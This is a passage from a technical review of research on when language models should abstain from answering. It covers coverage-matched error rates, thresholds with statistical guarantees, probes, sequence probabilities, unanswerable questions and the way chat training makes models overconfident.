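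A fair comparison of error rates must hold coverage (the share of questions answered) fixed. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right has a lower error rate than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, but the second might also get 99% right on its most confident 5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted each threshold until the untrained model answered as many questions as the model trained with TruthRL. At that coverage, the TruthRL model's error rate averaged 26.9%, against 31.3% for the untrained model with a threshold on semantic entropy, a measure of how much sampled answers disagree in meaning.

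To find the source of this advantage, they split the error rate into parts. If q is the coverage and r₀ is the starting model's error rate when it answers everything, then

error rate = r₀/q − G_ans − ((1 − q)/q) × G_dis

G_ans, the answering ability, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis, the distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong. A threshold doesn't change the answers, so its G_ans is zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's conservative result, r₀ = 0.325, q = 0.544 and G_dis = 0.52, so the formula gives 0.60 − 0 − 0.84 × 0.52, or about 0.16, the error rate found earlier.

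| Method | Share of withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Threshold on average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 59.5% |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

The plain probability was by far the worst at identifying wrong answers. Semantic entropy matched the trained model, but it requires ten extra answers per question, which a program groups by meaning. The entropy is low when most answers fall into one group. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average G_ans of about 5%. Training to abstain had improved the model's knowledge or reasoning, but its decisions about when to abstain were no better than decisions based on a good external score.

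The 59.5% does not apply directly to the MSP on multiple-choice questions, because the probability of a free-form answer can be split between different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". But the result does show that how well a threshold works depends on the quality of the score it is applied to.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and applied a threshold afterwards. Their most reliable score came from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. Thresholding the probe's score on these models gave an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The probe needs thousands of labelled questions, far more than choosing an MSP threshold does. A threshold also makes coverage easier to control. Moving it changes coverage immediately, while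 retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining moved its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

The threshold that scores best on a small sample may have a much higher error rate on new questions. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, address this by choosing thresholds from a cautious estimate. The user sets a maximum error rate α for the questions answered and a small probability δ of exceeding it. For each candidate threshold, the program counts the labelled answers that pass, n, and the errors among them. It then computes an upper confidence bound, a value that the true error rate exceeds only with some small probability γ. The simpler of their two bounds is

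observed error rate + √(ln(1/γ) / (2n))

The program keeps the threshold that accepts the most answers among those whose bound is at or below α. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target is unattainable. The more thresholds it checks, the more likely one is to have a misleadingly low error rate by chance, so the theorem uses γ = δ/K for K candidates. As with Geifman and El-Yaniv's rule, the score need not be calibrated. A poor score only reduces the number of questions the program can answer.

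Such guarantees need more data than Plaut and colleagues used. The second bound, Clopper–Pearson, uses the exact binomial distribution and is usually tighter. Even if all 20 answers in a sample were right and the user considered only one threshold, with γ = 0.05, the lowest limit it could guarantee on the error rate would be 14%. Guaranteeing a limit of 5% would require 59 accepted answers with no errors.

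A looser target could still have prevented results like Mistral 7B's −5.0. A conservative score is negative exactly when more than a third of the answers given are wrong, so setting α to one third protects against scoring worse than never answering. With a single threshold that accepts all 20 answers, at most two could be wrong.

Dong and Shinnou tested the method with semantic entropy on seven models, repeating each test with 100 random splits of the data. With a target error rate of 10% and the Clopper–Pearson bound, Qwen2.5-14B answered 86.5% of a set of commonsense questions with an error rate of 9.2%, compared with 16.8% when it answered all of them. Vicuna 7B, which was wrong 41% of the time, had no qualifying threshold in 66 of the 100 splits.

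The theorem does not quite cover these experiments. It requires the candidate thresholds to be fixed in advance, but the published algorithm takes them from the labelled data. The algorithm also tests each threshold at the full δ instead of dividing δ among them. Dong and Shinnou justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds in a set order and needs no division. But fixed-sequence testing must stop at the first failure, while their algorithm continues and keeps the last threshold that passes.

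Returning no threshold also satisfies the guarantee. With a 5% target, the method found a threshold for Vicuna 13B in only 14 of 100 splits of the commonsense questions, and the model's error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. When the method does return a threshold, the error rate can therefore exceed the target more often than δ suggests.

The theorem also assumes that the labelled and future questions come from the same source, and that the model and its way of generating answers stay fixed. If a threshold is certified on a mixture of school science and commonsense questions, the guarantee covers that mixture, but not either subject alone or a new kind of question.

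## Tests in other settings and the effect of chat training

Plaut and colleagues used multiple-choice benchmark questions because each has exactly one right answer, which a model can give in a single token. This excludes partly right answers and right answers that can be worded in several ways. They also excluded base models, many of which did not follow the answer format, so the experiment could not show what chat training had changed. Reasoning models such as o1 and o3-mini, which write out long working before they answer, were excluded because their token probabilities were not available. Later work covers some of these gaps.

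### Stated confidence on medical questions

A user who can't see token probabilities can still ask the model to rate its confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared these ratings with token probabilities. Seven chat models answered 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

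The ratings were high and barely varied. Typical values ranged from 90 for Llama 3 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, while accuracy ranged from 53% for Phi-3-Mini to 88% for GPT-4o. A nearly constant score can't rank answers well, and the ratings had AUROCs of only 52% to 68%, compared with 67% to 83% for the token probabilities. The token probability had the higher AUROC for every model. Results were consistent on about 10,000 further questions in English, French and Chinese.

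Four of the seven models, or close versions of them, were also in the fifteen-model test, so these results are mainly evidence that the finding holds on new questions. The models were again overconfident overall. Exam questions also list the possible answers, which doctors don't have when they see patients.

### Longer answers

If an answer has more than one token, the obvious extension of the MSP is the probability of the whole sequence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

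P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.36 for twenty tokens and about 0.00004 for two hundred. A long answer made of likely tokens can therefore score far below a short one made of less likely tokens.

Averaging over the tokens removes this penalty, but predictable words can then raise the average even when the model is unsure of the answer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 as a one-word answer. If it instead writes a twenty-token sentence in which "Paris" has a probability of 0.5 and the other nineteen tokens have 0.99 each, the geometric average is 0.96, although the model is just as unsure of the city. Different wordings also split an answer's probability, as in the earlier Washington example.

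In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested whole-sequence probability as a predictor of correctness on more than ten models from the Qwen and Olmo families. They used six benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge, programming and instruction following, and eight decoding methods (rules for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities). Whether probability predicted correctness depended on what they compared.

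For most chat models and benchmarks, more probable responses were more often correct across the questions in a benchmark, regardless of decoding method. The correlation was strongest on mathematics problems. It was less consistent for base models, whose more probable responses were usually worse on the instruction-following benchmark.

These correlations can make the relationship between probability and accuracy look stronger than it is. Zenn and Geiping sorted the responses into ten groups by probability and correlated the groups' average probability with their accuracy. If accuracy rose in equal steps from 50% in the lowest group to 59% in the highest, the correlation could be perfect, but the AUROC would be only about 53%. Part of the correlation could also come from length, if harder problems need longer solutions. The correlation was higher where accuracy was higher (r = 0.59 for chat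 models). Lucky guesses can help produce this pattern in multiple-choice tests.

Among repeated responses to the same question, the relation between probability and correctness mostly disappeared. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses per question and found correlations spread evenly around zero, with a positive average only on the mathematics benchmark. Weighting the responses by probability in a vote often gave worse results than counting them equally. Changing a decoding method's settings nearly always produced more probable responses, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat ordinary sampling that favours likely tokens, even with the best setting chosen in hindsight.

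Abstention depends on comparing probabilities across different questions, and in those comparisons probability did help predict correctness. The negative results are evidence against using probability to pick the best of several answers to the same question.

### Questions with no answer

All the questions so far had a right answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) assembled 2,079 questions about images and documents and made 942 of them unanswerable. They masked parts of images, hid pages, altered numbers, added contradictory captions or rewrote the question to ask for something the source didn't contain. Human annotators confirmed that 98% of a sample were unanswerable.

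On one vision-language model, Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, MSP scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on a measure where chance is 0.50. Even when chosen on the test questions, the best MSP threshold withheld every answer.

This is consistent with the multiple-choice results, because detecting a wrong answer is a different problem from detecting an unanswerable question. The MSP is low when the model spreads its probability over several tokens, as it may when asked which of four drugs treats a disease if it hasn't learned the answer. But if someone removes the page with last year's sales figure from a document, the model may still give one number on the remaining pages much more probability than any other. The MSP is then high even though the evidence for an answer is missing.

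Madhusudhan and colleagues also scored abstentions differently, counting them as correct only if the question has no answer. They therefore treat withholding a wrong answer to an answerable question as a mistake, whereas Plaut and colleagues reward it. The prompts in Madhusudhan and colleagues' test asked for an explanation before the final answer, and the description of the test doesn't specify which token's MSP the program used. This test of one model is weak evidence about MSP thresholds in general, but it shows that good results on answerable questions may not carry over to tests that include unanswerable ones.

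Changing the prompt helped more. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1% of the unanswerable image questions and 17% of the unanswerable document questions. A prompt that stressed the harm of mistakes and told the model to say "I Don't Know" if unsure raised these figures to 42% and 71%. The share of answerable questions the model got right fell by only one to three percentage points.

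Even with the stronger prompt and step-by-step reasoning, the model's abstention rate depended heavily on the type of missing evidence. It abstained on 86% of document questions whose evidence the team had removed, but on only 38% of those with a contradictory caption. Among image questions, it abstained on 79% of those rewritten to be impossible and 26% of those with parts of the image missing.

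### Signals inside the model

The MSP is computed only from a model's output probabilities. A probe, the small classifier described earlier, instead uses the model's internal activations and can be applied before the model starts to answer. Researchers have trained linear probes on general trivia questions to predict, from the activations at the end of the question, whether the model will answer correctly. They used open models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

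The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions, where they beat both the models' stated confidence and predictors with no access to the activations. In models that sometimes replied "I don't know", those replies tended to coincide with low probe scores. But the probes did not generalise well to mathematical reasoning, possibly because a model may have no settled answer to a mathematics problem until it has worked through it. Beating stated confidence is a modest achievement, given how badly it did on the medical questions, and does not establish that these probes beat the MSP.

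Another kind of probe is used to find the right answer itself. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave models logic problems in which a statement was true, false or unknown, with equal numbers of each. They compared three ways of reading an answer from Qwen3.5-9B on problems with unfamiliar vocabulary.

| Way of reading the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the activations just before the answer | 83% |
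| Probability of the first token of each label | 57% |
| Probability of the whole answer, including a closing tag | 33% |

Choosing labels by the whole-answer score was no better than chance because it gave "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems. Yan and colleagues then added one constant to the score of "true" and another to the score of "false", the same for every problem, which raised accuracy to 60%. They fitted the constants without labelled answers, but had to assume how common each label should be.

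In one problem whose answer was "true", the original scores gave "unknown" about 86% of the probability shared by the three labels. After the correction, "true" had about 64%. A general bias towards "unknown" had produced the confident wrong answer. Such a bias raises the confidence of every answer with that label, right or wrong, which makes the MSP a worse predictor of correctness.

These probes learned the task from labelled examples, so their accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the answer, not that the model uses it. They also don't predict whether the model's own answer will be right. The whole-answer score failed in base models too, so chat training can't be the only cause of distorted probabilities.

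### Why chat training raises confidence

Chat training often includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. That goal favours different probabilities from pretraining. Suppose option B is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of two-option question, and the model gives B a probability of q. As explained earlier, the pretraining loss is lowest at q = 0.7. If training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

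0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The model does best by always choosing B, and nothing in the reward favours a probability of 0.7.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which stops q from reaching 1. If the starting model was calibrated and gave B a probability of p, the best q under a standard penalty of strength β satisfies

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p / (1 − p)) + (2p − 1) / β

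With β = 0.2, starting probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 become 0.80, 0.95 and 0.998. All three are now too high, but they stay in the same order. In this idealised case, training worsens calibration without changing the AUROC, which is roughly the pattern that Plaut and colleagues found in the better models. Real training also rewards qualities such as tone and helpfulness, which could change the order.

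Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, studied how far the calibration of base models extends beyond single tokens. They drew 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They measured confidence as the share of responses in the largest group. For a one-letter answer, this share estimates the letter's probability, so the MSP is a special case.

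The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues starts from the pretraining loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its responses agree. It could lower its loss by making the favoured answer slightly less likely on all such questions. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. A model can make such an adjustment only if, before it writes the first word, it has information about how its answers will be distributed. The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, but not for models trained on rewards or for those that reason first.

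In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered in a word or a sentence. Chat models were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the effect of chat training on calibration depends on the stage. The model was fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example replies using the same kind of loss as pretraining. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, made calibration much worse.

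*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar jump for versions of Llama 3.1 8B on medical multiple-choice questions.

| Training after pretraining | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.149 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.251 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.252 |

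Most of the damage happened in the DPO stage, and the last stage added almost none, even though it rewards right answers directly. The reward calculation above shows which way such training pushes a model, but how far the model moves depends on the details of the training.

### Correcting a chat model with its base model

If the base model is still calibrated, it can serve as a reference for the chat model. Luo and colleagues use it to choose a temperature, the constant that divides the logits. Researchers normally fit the temperature on labelled questions, but Luo and colleagues use unlabelled ones and choose the temperature that brings the chat model's option probabilities closest to the base model's.

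Fitting the chat model's temperature to match the base model's probabilities on every question makes the chat model underconfident. Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.6 and the chat model chooses B. The 0.6 describes how often A is right, not B, and the chat model's choice is more likely to be right because chat training usually improves accuracy. Questions where the models disagree can also push the temperature up without limit. With two options, the chat model always gives its choice at least 0.5, so if the base model gives that choice less than 0.5, a higher temperature always brings the two probabilities closer. With three or more options, a finite temperature can be best if the base model prefers the chat model's second choice, so the similar result that Luo and colleagues state for any number of options doesn't hold in general.

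One solution is to fit the temperature only on questions where the base model and the chat model choose the same answer. On MMLU, this method reduced Gemma 3 12B's calibration error from 0.237 to 0.086, and Llama 3 70B's from 0.129 to 0.078. Fitting the temperature on labelled questions instead gave 0.097 and 0.084, but used only a small labelled set for each subject. The method can also use a base model other than the one the chat model was trained from. Using the base version of Gemma 3 12B lowered GPT-4o's calibration error on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

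A user could then apply the break-even rule for abstention without labelled questions, as long as the remaining error is acceptable. Luo and colleagues also report higher accuracy among the answers above each threshold, but they did not hold coverage fixed, so this is not evidence of a better ranking.

*BaseCal*, by Tan, Yang and colleagues, avoids the problem of disagreement by feeding the chat model's response into the base model and averaging the probabilities that the base model assigns to the response's tokens. The confidence then always refers to the chat model's own answer, but each response requires running the base model as well, and averaging can hide a low probability on the token that matters.

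### Reasoning models and access to probabilities

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of the answer token depends on the reasoning it has just written. If r is the reasoning, the overall probability of answering B is

P(B | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(B | x, r)

with the sum running over every possible piece of reasoning. Suppose that 30 of 50 attempts at a question reason their way to B and 20 to C, and that each then gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.99. The MSP is 0.99 every time, although the model reaches B in only 60% of its attempts. The doubt is in the reasoning, and the MSP at the answer no longer shows it.

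Agreement between attempts is also an imperfect measure of confidence. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason step by step through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many attempts gave other answers. The models were therefore underconfident by this measure. Chat models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on the school problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

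There is still no solid evidence on how well the answer token's probability predicts correctness after long reasoning. Zenn and Geiping switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 chat models in their main experiments because they limited responses to 3,072 tokens. In other tests, reasoning models were typically overconfident on knowledge questions, and more so with deeper reasoning. Those tests included o3-mini, which does not provide token probabilities, so they must have used another measure of confidence.

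Even without long reasoning, MSP can be used only when token probabilities are available. OpenAI's interface supplied them for GPT-4o, but Madhusudhan and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they tested the MSP threshold only on Qwen. It is unclear whether the leading providers offer token probabilities for their newest models. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can compute them directly.
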